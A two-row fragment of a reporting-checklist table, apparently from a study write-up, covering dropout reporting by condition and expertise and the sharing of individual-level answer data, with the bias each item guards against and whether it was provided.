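| **Dropouts:** how many people left or withheld tasks, and why, by condition and expertise | Comparing groups that chance made similar but dropout made different | Yes, but not by expertise |
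| **Individual-level data:** one row per answer, with anonymous labels for the person and the item | Treating repeated answers as independent, with no way for others to check | No |
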